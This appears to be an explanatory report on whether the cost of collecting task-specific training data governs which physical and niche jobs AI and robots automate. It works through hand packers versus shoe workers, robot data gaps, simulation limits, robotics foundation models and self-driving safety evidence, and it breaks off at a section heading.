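# Data collection costs and the automation of physical and niche work

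## What the claim says and the ideas needed to test it

A machine learning system learns a skill from examples, which somebody has to find or make. Most of the examples used to train chatbots were texts that people had already put on the internet. A firm that wants a robot to pack boxes, or software to handle one insurer's unusual claims, usually has to pay to gather examples. Some economists and AI researchers think this expense, more than any limit of the algorithms, determines which jobs firms automate and when.

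Two American occupations illustrate the reasoning. Hand packers fill, pad, seal and label cartons, while shoe and leather workers stitch, glue and resole. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, gives manual dexterity an importance score of 50 out of 100 for both, in its entries *Packers and Packagers, Hand* and *Shoe and Leather Workers and Repairers*. Their pay is also similar. Packers earned a mean of $18.05 an hour in May 2025 and shoe workers $18.83, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). But there were 559,820 packers and only 7,450 shoe workers, excluding the self-employed.

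If the data to teach a robot either packing or shoe work cost $50 million, that would be about $89 per packer and $6,700 per shoe worker, spread over every job in the occupation. The $50 million is invented, and using it for both jobs favors automating shoe work, since O*NET lists 26 tasks for shoe workers and 12 for packers. A robot maker that took over one packing job in twenty would replace about $1 billion of wages a year. The same share of shoe work comes to less than $15 million a year, so it would take more than three years to cover the cost of the data, without counting the cost of building the robots.

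### The claim, stated precisely

The claim is that firms automate tasks in order of D/H, starting with the lowest. D is the cost of task-specific data, meaning examples gathered to teach a system one particular task. H is the number of hours of human work that the trained system can replace over its useful life.

H covers only the work the system can really take over. It shrinks if the robot copes with one warehouse layout and no other, or if a firm trains a system on its own data and keeps it in-house. Wages and running costs come in too. If w is the hourly wage and c the cost of running the machine for as long as it takes to do an hour's worth of human work, automation pays when

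D/H + c < w

and the smallest H that satisfies this is the minimum viable scale. So the simple ordering by D/H works only among tasks whose wages and running costs are similar, as with packers and cobblers. Surgeons earn a mean of $175.17 an hour, nearly ten times a packer's wage, and a surgical task could therefore bear a far higher data cost per hour and still be worth automating.

The claim has a strong form and a weak form. Under the strong form, data cost is the main limit on automation, so a task is automated soon after a firm has enough examples of it, and differences in D/H explain most differences in timing between jobs. Under the weak form, data cost is one of several limits, along with hardware, engineering, regulation and the slowness of firms to reorganise. If firms leave a task to people even though it has a large workforce and cheap, plentiful data, that counts against the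 strong form but is consistent with the weak one.

Among economists, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) come close to the strong form of the claim in *Data-Driven Automation*. They treat data as the bottleneck of modern AI, and in their model machines get better at a task only as data for it builds up, with diminishing returns. This is an assumption of the model, so it can't count as evidence that nothing else holds automation back. If a worker produces ψᴸ units of a task and a unit of capital produces ψᴷ, firms hand the task to machines once r/ψᴷ falls below w/ψᴸ, where r is the price of capital and w is again the wage. The model departs from the claim by treating data as a by-product of doing the work, so nobody pays the lump sum D that protects the cobbler. Common tasks would still tend to be automated first, because they generate more data. The model also allows for data spillover, where data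 from one task improves performance on another, which makes it hard to say what the data for any single task cost.

### How a machine learns a task

The most direct way to teach a robot is by demonstration. A demonstration is one recording of a task, including what was seen and the actions taken. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the example of towel folding. A person repeatedly steers the robot through the fold by remote control, which is called teleoperation, while cameras film from several angles and the robot logs the position of every motor. Training then adjusts the model until, given the same view, it outputs the movement the person chose. The office equivalent is a screen recording with the clicks and keystrokes.

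Few developers now start from scratch. In pretraining, a model learns from broad, general data, and in fine-tuning it trains briefly on data for a specific task. A law firm, for example, can take a language model that a developer has pretrained on the internet and fine-tune it on the firm's own past cases. Thousands of customers share the cost of pretraining, so D shrinks to the cost of the fine-tuning data. Robot foundation models use the same approach, learning from many physical activities before anyone adapts them to a particular task or machine. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that one of its models adapts to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. If a few hours were also enough for any new task, the claim would fail. But the announcement was about new bodies, and moving known skills to a new pair of arms is probably a lot easier than learning to resole a boot.

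In-context learning goes further and doesn't change the model's weights, which are its stored numerical settings. For example, a clerk can paste five correctly coded invoices into a chat window and ask the model to code a sixth from the pattern in the first five. Where this works, D is a few minutes of the clerk's time.

These methods differ in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People need relatively little: O*NET puts on-the-job training at a few days to a year for packers, and a few months to a year for shoe workers. Current AI systems need far more examples, and sceptics of fast automation argue that AI will need millions of recordings of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. The research group Forethought rejects this conclusion in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It argues that AI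 systems will soon do AI research themselves and will invent learning algorithms at least as sample-efficient as people. A thousand workers per job, recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, would then supply about 300 years of experience.

The main question is whether an algorithm developed on digital tasks would also work on physical ones. Forethought points out that a network trained on chess is bad at Go, yet one learning algorithm mastered both games. That seems right, but two board games are much more alike than spreadsheet work and leatherwork. The plan also treats jobs less equally than it sounds, since a thousand people is 0.2% of America's hand packers but 13% of its shoe workers. Forethought expects slower progress on skills specific to one role, which the AI would learn by shadowing the one person who has them.

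### Fixed costs and running costs

A fixed cost, such as designing a shoe-stitching robot, stays the same however much work the robot does, while a running cost, such as its electricity, rises with each unit of work. Data is mostly a fixed cost, which is why the claim is about its cost per unit of work.

It is not always a one-off, however. In the cost model of *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which deals with tasks of visual judgement, a firm collects a set of images at the start and then a fresh set of the same size several times a year. With n images, a cost of p for each, k renewals a year and a life of L years, the total is

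p × n × (1 + kL)

The price p is the worker's wage for the time one judgement takes, with a floor of five cents. At that floor, 10,000 images cost $500. Renewing them four times a year for five years brings the total to $10,500, of which $10,000 is upkeep. This upkeep does not grow with the number of items the system inspects, so it belongs in D even though it recurs.

Running costs seem to matter less, at least for language models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, charges business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks and still dominated usage. Anthropic interprets this as firms choosing tasks that are valuable and that the model does well, with little regard for price. This fits the claim, since models tend to be strong where examples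 are plentiful. But programmers being quicker to try new software would explain the usage pattern just as well.

### Why text had a head start

People wrote the web for their own reasons, and it gave AI developers a huge stock of examples of explaining, arguing and programming. Text also directly records the action a language model has to learn, because every sentence on a web page demonstrates which word to write next.

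Physical work leaves no such record. A video of someone folding a towel shows the towel and the hands but contains no motor commands, and Goldberg considers recovering precise finger movements from ordinary video an unsolved problem. He estimates the resulting shortfall in robot data at 100,000 years' worth, a figure that needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

Many niche desk jobs fall in between. Records of the work exist, but on one company's servers, and they often include the finished document without the checks and phone calls that went into it. Firms also guard these records. Forethought notes that the winning sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) rates tasks partly by data abundance, meaning whether examples exist online, in databases or in digital archives. That is a sensible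 first sorting, but the cost of getting data from a public web page is very different from the cost of getting it from a private database.

### Three kinds of shortage

"Not enough data" can mean several things, and Forethought separates three of them, crediting the distinction to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means there are too few examples of the right kind. For example, a warehouse might film its packers filling a few hundred cartons, and a robot trained on that film might still occasionally crush a carton. More film of the same work would help.

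A shortage of quality means that the examples show the right skill at too low a standard. An insurer might have thousands of claims files, mostly completed by trainees. More trainee files would help little, so the insurer has to pay its best adjusters to work through cases step by step. AI companies already buy this kind of data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

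A shortage of coverage means that the skill is missing from the data. A model may have been trained on many finished spreadsheets but no recordings of someone building one. As far as the published sources show, no one has recorded cobblers prising off worn soles in the quantities needed to train a robot. Adding more of the existing data does not fix this, however cheap it is. Poor coverage is probably the usual problem in niche work, which makes it the kind of shortage that matters most to the claim, since someone has to record the work for the first time.

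### An early version of the claim

The idea predates the current generation of AI. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a machine replaces a worker only if it is as proficient and cost-effective as the worker, and that proficiency takes computing power and data. Computing power was becoming something anyone could rent, but data remained expensive and slow to gather in many fields, and copyright or privacy law sometimes blocked access to it. Hwang therefore expected commercial developers to skip fields where data cost more than the product could earn, so automation would proceed in a "fragmentary, domain specific way".

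Hwang directed this claim at studies that forecast automation from broad descriptions of human abilities, such as handling irregular objects. Hwang thought these descriptions were too coarse, because data for grasping an object in a well-lit room may be of little use underwater or in the dark, and the cost of collecting data differs by setting.

He also expected exceptions where developers could simulate a task, or let a system practise against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. In those cases computing power would substitute for data, and job losses might come faster. He thought robotics was the most likely example. Seven years later, that forecast had come half true. According to Goldberg, simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.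 Packing and shoe repair both require handling objects.

Pretraining has weakened Hwang's forecast more. A single language model now serves lawyers, programmers and sales staff, so automation of text-based work has spread much more broadly than "fragmentary" suggests. The word still fits physical work better. Hwang never held the strong form of the claim. He called technical proficiency necessary but not sufficient, and thought that local history and business habits might matter more than the economics.

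To test the claim on a particular job, a reader can work through five steps:

1. Diagnose whether data is what is missing, and if so which kind.
2. Estimate how much of it the task needs.
3. Price that amount from the cheapest source that would work, renewals included.
4. Compare the price, together with engineering and running costs, with the wages the system would replace.
5. Aggregate the results across tasks to see what they imply for the pace of job loss.

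## Checking whether data is what is missing

A firm can waste a lot of money by buying data for a robot whose gripper is too weak, or by waiting for better algorithms when a few thousand more examples would have been enough. Five tests help tell these cases apart. They are ordered roughly from the machine to its surroundings, and a clear failure in an early test can save the cost of running the later ones.

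### Can a person do the task through the machine?

Suppose a two-armed robot fails at packing cartons. Before blaming its training, the firm can have a person steer the same robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras see. If the person packs at close to the speed of a human packer, the arms, grippers and cameras are good enough, and the robot lacks control, which better data might supply. If a practised operator can't pack cartons with the robot either, more data for that robot probably won't help.

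A robot's speed affects c, the running cost per hour of human work replaced. A robot that packs at a quarter of human speed has four times the c of an otherwise identical robot that packs at human speed.

Research robots have done well on this test. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist's blog post, attributes much of the recent progress to ALOHA, a design for cheap robot arms that a person steers in pairs. A full four-armed mobile kit costs a little over $30,000, about what labs used to pay for a single arm. The cheap arms are much worse at returning to exactly the same point, yet they can do many more tasks, so a lack of precise hardware wasn't holding those tasks back. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports a similar view from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who says a humanoid's "brain" is harder to create than its body.

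A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one because the interface may be at fault. Remote operators usually feel nothing through the controls, judge depth from flat images and work with a slight delay. A simple check is to take the gripper off the robot and have a person use it by hand. If a cobbler can prise off a worn sole with it, the gripper is adequate and the problem is in the arm or the remote link.

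A successful test can also be misleading. The operator uses human judgement to decide what to do with a torn carton, and an hour of good packing doesn't show that the gripper will last a year.

The office equivalent is to give an experienced insurance adjuster only the screens, files and permissions the software would have. If she has to phone a garage to settle the claim, the software lacks access to information that more examples of finished claims won't provide.

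### Does more of the same data still help?

The next step is to train the system on a quarter of the demonstrations, then half, then all of them, and to test each version on cartons it was not trained on. If errors are still falling when all the demonstrations are used, the problem is too little data, and recording more should help. If errors have levelled off, the problem is the quality or coverage of the data, or the model.

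The most common mistake is probably testing on too few cartons. Suppose the robot packs 98% of cartons correctly after training on half the data and 99% after training on all of it. The extra data halved its errors, which a warehouse would gladly pay for, but detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,300 test cartons for each version. With 100 each, the two versions would often seem to perform equally well, and the firm would wrongly stop collecting data.

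The opposite mistake is to run the trials at the bench where the demonstrations were done. Errors then fall, but the robot learns only about that bench. Varied data is harder to get than a lot of data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, by the same blogger, points out that factories had over four million industrial arms in 2023, but that deployed robots yield very little useful data because most of them repeat one task in one place.

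### Does a better model do better on the same data?

A firm can keep its examples fixed and change the model. If performance improves a lot, the model was at least part of the problem, and waiting for the next one may be cheaper than recording more demonstrations. If a clearly stronger model does no better, the data is more likely to be the problem.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, and roboticists soon tried it on robots. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting the model to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. After five iterations it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

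The chip maker Nvidia ran something closer to a controlled test. Its ASPIRE framework has a model write control programs for a robot, run them, trace what went wrong, fix the code and store what works. On the day Astra was released, the team replaced the previous model with it. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) that by the next morning the system had a 99% success rate on the 80 simulated tasks of one benchmark and 100% on selected tasks from two others. One night is hardly long enough to collect new demonstrations, so the results are due to the model.

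Astra has also beaten models built for robots. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an Nvidia study in which an agent running Astra succeeded in 74.8% of trials on a simulated handling benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models. Astra needed a coding tool to reach that score. It scored 66.3% when it produced the robot's movements directly, according to the Chinese journalist 宋 (Song, 2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*.

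Astra performs well on a real robot but is expensive to run. The data company Toloka tested it on a physical two-armed robot, and Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports 90% success on the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30% for conventional control software. Each episode cost about $5. A hand packer's hourly wage of $18.05 would pay for fewer than four episodes, and a packer surely handles more than four cartons an hour. Using Astra therefore cuts D almost to nothing but raises c far above w. The price will probably drop, as the cost of running language models has before.

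Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the closest of these experiments to in-context learning. Each language model controls a simulated humanoid on ten tasks drawn from homes and industry. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes as its only task-specific data, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

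These results have two weaknesses as evidence that task-specific data no longer matters. Most come from simulators, and O'Shei warns that such scores often don't hold up in real workplaces. Astra also struggles with exact contact. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) reports in *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) that GPT-6 did well on coarse tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle that needs precise contact and control of force. Fitting a sole looks much more like the puzzle than like picking an object off a table.

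The comparison also somewhat understates the role of data. A newer general model usually has a better design and has also learned from a larger amount of general data, so "same data" is true only of the task-specific data. This difference need not matter to a warehouse, which doesn't pay for the pretraining. It matters more for the claim, because the cost of data may have moved from the single task to a pool of data that all customers share.

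### Do examples of the skill exist anywhere?

If recordings of the skill exist, the remaining questions are who owns them and whether they include the actions as well as the results. If there are none, the problem is coverage, and someone has to record the skill.

Whether recordings of a task exist doesn't settle whether a robot has enough data to learn it. There may be plenty of footage of cobblers at work, but film doesn't record how hard they pull. A skill that nobody has recorded may also be close to one that somebody has, so that data spillover helps. For example, a robot that has learned to stitch leather bags has probably learned much of what it needs for shoes. The cheapest check is to fine-tune a robot foundation model on a few dozen demonstrations of the new task and see how well it performs.

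For physical skills in general, the best-known view is that training examples barely exist. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 and estimated the data gap at 100,000 years.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large model. As a rough check, a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, which would take some 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, collected by many people and robots in under a year. At that rate, a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take about 100,000 years to build.

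A separate estimate gives a similar ratio. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which reviews models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, estimates that one leading robot dataset has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as large language model corpora.

The gap is real, but the 100,000-year wait assumes a constant pace of collection, and that pace has increased. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that one company, Scale AI, gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data, or over 11 years' worth, within a year. At that pace, the wait falls to less than 9,000 years, and other firms are collecting too. The November 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* finds reported totals of 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data for individual leading systems, so Goldberg's figure of one year was about right for a single model.

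*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, assumes that a robot produces ten a second and is usefully busy about a tenth of the time, and arrives at 70,000 robot-years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take 70 years. The blogger then assumes ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for each year of robot data, divides by ten twice, and gets 0.7 years, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars. Dividing twice is generous. If the extra data adds to the robot data, each robot-year brings 21 years of experience and the fleet needs more than three years, which is still far less than 100,000.

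All these figures describe a general-purpose robot. A firm that only wants a robot to pack cartons doesn't need a dataset the size of the internet, so the gap isn't an estimate of D for packing. It does help explain why firms can't yet start from a robot model as cheaply as they can start from a language model for office software.

### Why simulation and video don't simply fill the gap

Simulation could in principle produce unlimited practice data, including motor commands. Goldberg attributes its poor record with handling objects to the physics of contact. When a gripper closes on something, the edges and surfaces in contact keep changing, the materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness that is hard to measure. Small errors in modeling any of these produce motions that look right in simulation but fail on a real robot, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality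 gap. Simulation works better for walking, probably because a robot can correct a slightly misplaced foot with its next step but can't undo dropping a glass.

OpenAI tested the limits of simulated practice in 2019 with a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The researchers kept varying the simulated friction and weights so that the hand would not rely on one inaccurate simulation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that after 13,000 years of simulated experience, the best system unscrambled the cube about 20% to 60% of the time. The hand had far more practice than any human, so its failures were not due to too little practice.

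Simulators have improved since. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise*, on Nvidia's blog, that simulation now helps researchers teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Nvidia has also announced GraspGen-X, a grasping model that learned from billions of simulated grasps and works with any gripper a user shows it. Nvidia sells the chips that run these simulations, which is a reason to discount its claims somewhat. Still, Goldberg's verdict now looks too pessimistic for rigid parts such as gears. It may hold up longer for materials that bend, such as leather and cardboard.

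Video, by contrast, shows real physics but provides no measurements. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, which would cover only a third of the data gap he estimates even if all of it were usable. Developers have responded by filming people at work from the worker's point of view. One recent Nvidia model learned partly from 20,000 hours of such footage, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

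### Engineering first, or data first?

Goldberg recommends that robot makers start with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules for seeing, planning and moving. These modules are based on geometry and physics, and engineers can test and fix them one at a time. Combining them with learned models makes a robot reliable enough to sell for one narrow job. The robot then collects data as it works, which improves it and prepares it for similar jobs. His examples are the robotaxi company Waymo and the package-sorting firm Ambi Robotics. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, so he has a stake in the argument. He accepts that purely data-driven robots will eventually win and disputes only how soon.

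Goldberg proposes paying engineers up front so that data becomes a by-product of paid work. This lowers D but gives the firm a new fixed cost.

Goldberg also moderated the companion debate, which closed a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in the same issue of the journal. The organisers assigned the speakers their sides, according to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's commentary on the recording. The speakers drifted back towards their own, more moderate views during the session, so their opening positions are best read as strong cases for each side.

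Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for data. Rus said that equations from physics work in controlled settings but break down outside them. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how her team fits volunteers with sensors to record their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure while they chop vegetables and pour liquids. Tedrake cited a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples of varying size and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes, which engineers once had to program by hand. Garg said that data had given a fragmented field a common foundation.

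Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued the other side. Billard said that only new information helps, and that students need good examples more than they need many. Park objected to the expense, and to systems that handle more than 99% of cases when failures in the rest can kill people, as with self-driving cars. Kaelbling warned of robots that "work, until they suddenly don't".

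Both sides agreed that robots need data but disagreed about how much knowledge engineers should build in beforehand. That choice affects D, because a robot that starts with the laws of motion needs fewer examples to learn to throw a ball. So whether data is short depends on the method. The apple slicer is good evidence that broad data gives robots skills nobody programmed, but it doesn't resolve Park's point, because recovering from most slips is a lower standard than almost never failing.

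Forecasts also differ widely. In the interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will run a household unaided. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg did not expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years, and he thought the skilled trades were very safe.

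### OpenAI closed its robotics group twice

OpenAI's decisions are a useful check because the company had money, talent and a strong interest in the answer. It told VentureBeat that it had decided in October 2020 to close its first robotics group, though the closure is often dated to 2021, when the news came out.

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who ran its robotics group, explained why the group closed in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?*. He said that progress came fastest where data was plentiful, and that robotics had nothing like the text used in pretraining. Pretraining, he said, gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" than the self-generated practice his group had bet on. His account supports the data explanation, and few people were better placed to judge. But he also mentioned the computing power that video models need, the difficulty of running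 large models fast enough to control a robot, and OpenAI's focus on general intelligence. He thought a robotics company would have continued the work. An OpenAI spokesperson gave another reason, that training models with human feedback was bringing faster progress.

OpenAI later rebuilt its robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) dates this to 2024, while The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* says it began in January 2025. Huxiu found that by September 2026 the company was advertising 27 robotics jobs, including managers for large-scale collection of real robot data, which suggests it had decided to pay for the data it had lacked.

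Two months later OpenAI broke the group up again. It told Shao that its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on video-generation models, but that general models such as Astra had since proved able to control robots directly. The researchers moved to the main research group and the hardware staff to the applied one. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, with a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, so saving money may also have been a reason for the breakup. It still plans to show a humanoid in 2027.

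OpenAI gave scarce data as a reason for leaving robotics, and six years later gave strong general models as a reason for not needing a separate team. If OpenAI is right, the result of the data test for a given job can change within a year, so a firm should repeat the test before signing a large contract for demonstrations. Tedrake is more cautious in O'Shei's account, because companies on factory floors gather data about particular sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

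### Would something else stop deployment anyway?

The last test is to imagine that the system works perfectly tomorrow and ask what would still prevent its use. A packing robot has to fit the conveyor and the label printer. Claims software has to connect to the insurer's old databases, and somebody has to answer for a wrongly refused claim. If problems like these would block the system, cheaper data won't make automation happen sooner. If nothing serious remains, it makes sense to estimate how much data the task needs. The answer can mislead because firms sometimes blame regulation for a product that isn't ready, and regulators often relax their rules once they have evidence.

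Self-driving cars are the best check on the strong form of the claim because examples of driving cost so little to collect. A car with cameras records what the driver saw, and its electronics log the steering and braking, so an ordinary commute produces the kind of demonstration that towel-folding robots lack. The amount of human work to replace is also enormous, so D/H should be about as low as for any physical job. Under the claim, driving should have been among the first jobs automated.

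Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2025 Waymo had counted 127 million driverless miles. Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles under its driver-assistance software by the end of that year, nearly fifty times as many, but Tesla didn't open its first robotaxi service until June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and use detailed maps while Tesla's rely on cameras, but it suggests that the quantity of data did not decide which company came first.

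Rare events caused part of the delay. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would occur only about 13 times in Waymo's 127 million. Waymo handles unfamiliar circumstances by having people guide the car remotely, which is partial automation and adds to c. A defender of the strong form can fairly attribute this part of the delay to a lack of data on rare events. The relevant D is then the cost of the data needed to reach the reliability the job requires, which for driving is far higher than the cost of recording commutes.

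Proving that a system is safe is a separate expense from training it, and requires data even if the system has nothing left to learn. If a harm occurs at rate r, a system has to run for about 3/r without causing it before anyone can be 95% confident that it does better than r. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a robotaxi company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven about half that distance by September 2025, sixteen years after the project began. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be used to assess safety after fewer miles.

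One serious accident can also undo years of work. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Driving is therefore strong evidence against the strong form of the claim, but not against the weak form. How far this applies to other work depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a warehouse accepts one crushed carton in a thousand, the same formula requires 3,000 cartons without a failure, which takes 50 hours at one a minute. Mistakes in surgery and electrical work are more serious, as they are in driving, so the need to prove safety and settle liability could delay robots long after the data is cheap to collect.

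## Estimating how much data a physical task needs

Teaching a robot a new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations, a roboticist says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors as well, but the company Physical Intelligence does both with only cameras. Extra demonstrations apparently made up for the missing sense of touch.

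Hundreds of demonstrations is a reasonable first guess for filling a carton or pressing a sole onto a shoe. But a single demonstration is now enough for a robot to succeed at some tasks more than half the time, while no affordable number would make it reliable at others. The number needed depends mostly on how much general data the model has already been trained on and how often the robot may fail.

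### The scaling law

A scaling law is a measured formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, computing or model size. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the California robotics startup published in November 2025, gives one for robots:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^α

L is the model's error on a particular task after fine-tuning, measured by how far its predicted movements are from the demonstrator's on recordings left out of training. D is the amount of general pretraining data, which Generalist counts in recorded movement sequences. (In D/H, D is a cost.) Dc is a constant that the researchers fit to their measurements. It equals the amount of data at which the predicted error would be 1, so it only sets the scale. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as D grows. The amount of task-specific data stays the same.

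Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^−α, whatever Dc is. The values of α below are illustrative.

| α | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times | about 2,200 times |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times | 100 times |

A developer with an exponent of 0.1 can't make a robot reliable just by collecting more data, while one with an exponent of 0.5 might. But L measures how far the robot's movements differ from the demonstrator's, not how often the robot fails. A robot can move a little differently from the demonstrator and still close the carton, or copy the movement almost perfectly and drop a glass.

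### Three models from one company

Generalist's published results for three successive robot foundation models are the best public evidence on how pretraining changes the need for task-specific data.

Generalist pretrained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of data from people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. It also trained copies on different portions of this data, then fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks. Copies pretrained on more data made smaller errors on all 16. In blind comparisons on real robots, using copies fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, the average success rate also rose with pretraining. Different people had collected the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, so the gains didn't come from overlap between the two.

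Model size also mattered. A version with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) soon stopped improving with more data, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A firm whose errors have levelled off may therefore have too small a model, rather than too little or too much data.

GEN-0 still needed a lot of task-specific data to perform very well. The 5.6 hours were 1% of the task-specific data Generalist had. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining set with all 550 or more hours of that data.

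GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained from scratch on more than half a million hours. Generalist adapted it to each task with about one hour of robot data and reported an average success rate of 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. It published separate figures for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
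| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These rows reproduce the published averages, so the 99% probably applies to three repetitive jobs. Two of them are close to what hand packers do, so the result is more relevant to packing than to most physical work. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task and that some jobs need more than 99%.

Generalist also showed long runs in which nobody had to step in, including one of 1,800 blocks packed in a row and another of more than 100 phones. The 3/r formula used for robotaxis gives a failure rate below one in 600 for the blocks, but only below three in 100 for the phones. If the company filmed many runs and showed the best, these bounds are too low.

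More data can't easily explain the whole improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1. The pretraining set nearly doubled, which at α = 0.3 would cut prediction error by about 17%, but failures on these tasks fell from 36% to 1%. Either success is very sensitive to small changes in prediction error, or much of the gain came from other changes. Generalist lists several, including better pretraining methods, learning from experience and human guidance.

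GEN-1.5, from August 2026, is closest to in-context learning. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how a person records a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, for example with a pair of handheld grippers. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then tries the task with no change to the model's weights. Across ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small updates to the weights, the success rate rose to 83%.

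Generalist concludes that the cost of adapting a robot becomes negligible after enough pretraining. If that were true at the reliability employers need, the claim that firms automate in order of D/H would be much weaker for physical work. It isn't true yet. A failure rate of 17 cartons in 100 is too high for a packing job, and Generalist itself describes skills learned in context as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. Still, nine months earlier the company was using hours of task-specific data, so the trend clearly supports the view that general models will make such data cheap.

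### How general data replaces task-specific data

A robot that learns to close cartons without pretraining must learn how cardboard bends, how hard to grip it and what to do after a slip from recordings of cartons alone. Much of this also applies to drawers, bags and shoeboxes. A pretrained model already has some of these skills, so the firm's own demonstrations mostly have to show which ones to use and in what order. GEN-1.5 fits this explanation, since its ten updates change the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares them to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

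A firm would like to know how many hours of its own data each extra hour of pretraining saves. Generalist reports that in some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data after nearly twice the pretraining. The training methods also changed, so this is only a rough guide to how much data the extra pretraining saved.

The exchange also depends on how much the tasks overlap. Folding a T-shirt has a lot in common with folding a towel. Judging how far a half-glued sole will give under pressure probably has little in common with any warehouse task, so doubling the warehouse footage wouldn't help much. Because of this coverage problem, data spillover should help employers of packers sooner than employers of cobblers.

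The company's results don't form a single curve of success against data, because they come from different models and tasks. The company got 59% success with a few seconds of data, 83% with five minutes and 99% with one hour. The 83% is for GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, while the 99% is for an older model on longer tasks, after it had also learned from experience. Putting both on one curve would imply that 12 times the data cuts failures 17-fold, an exponent of about 1.1, which is more than twice the largest in the table above. GEN-0 would not fit on the curve at all, since its best results took 550 hours. A proper curve needs one model and one task, with only the amount of task-specific data changing.

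### Learning from film of human hands

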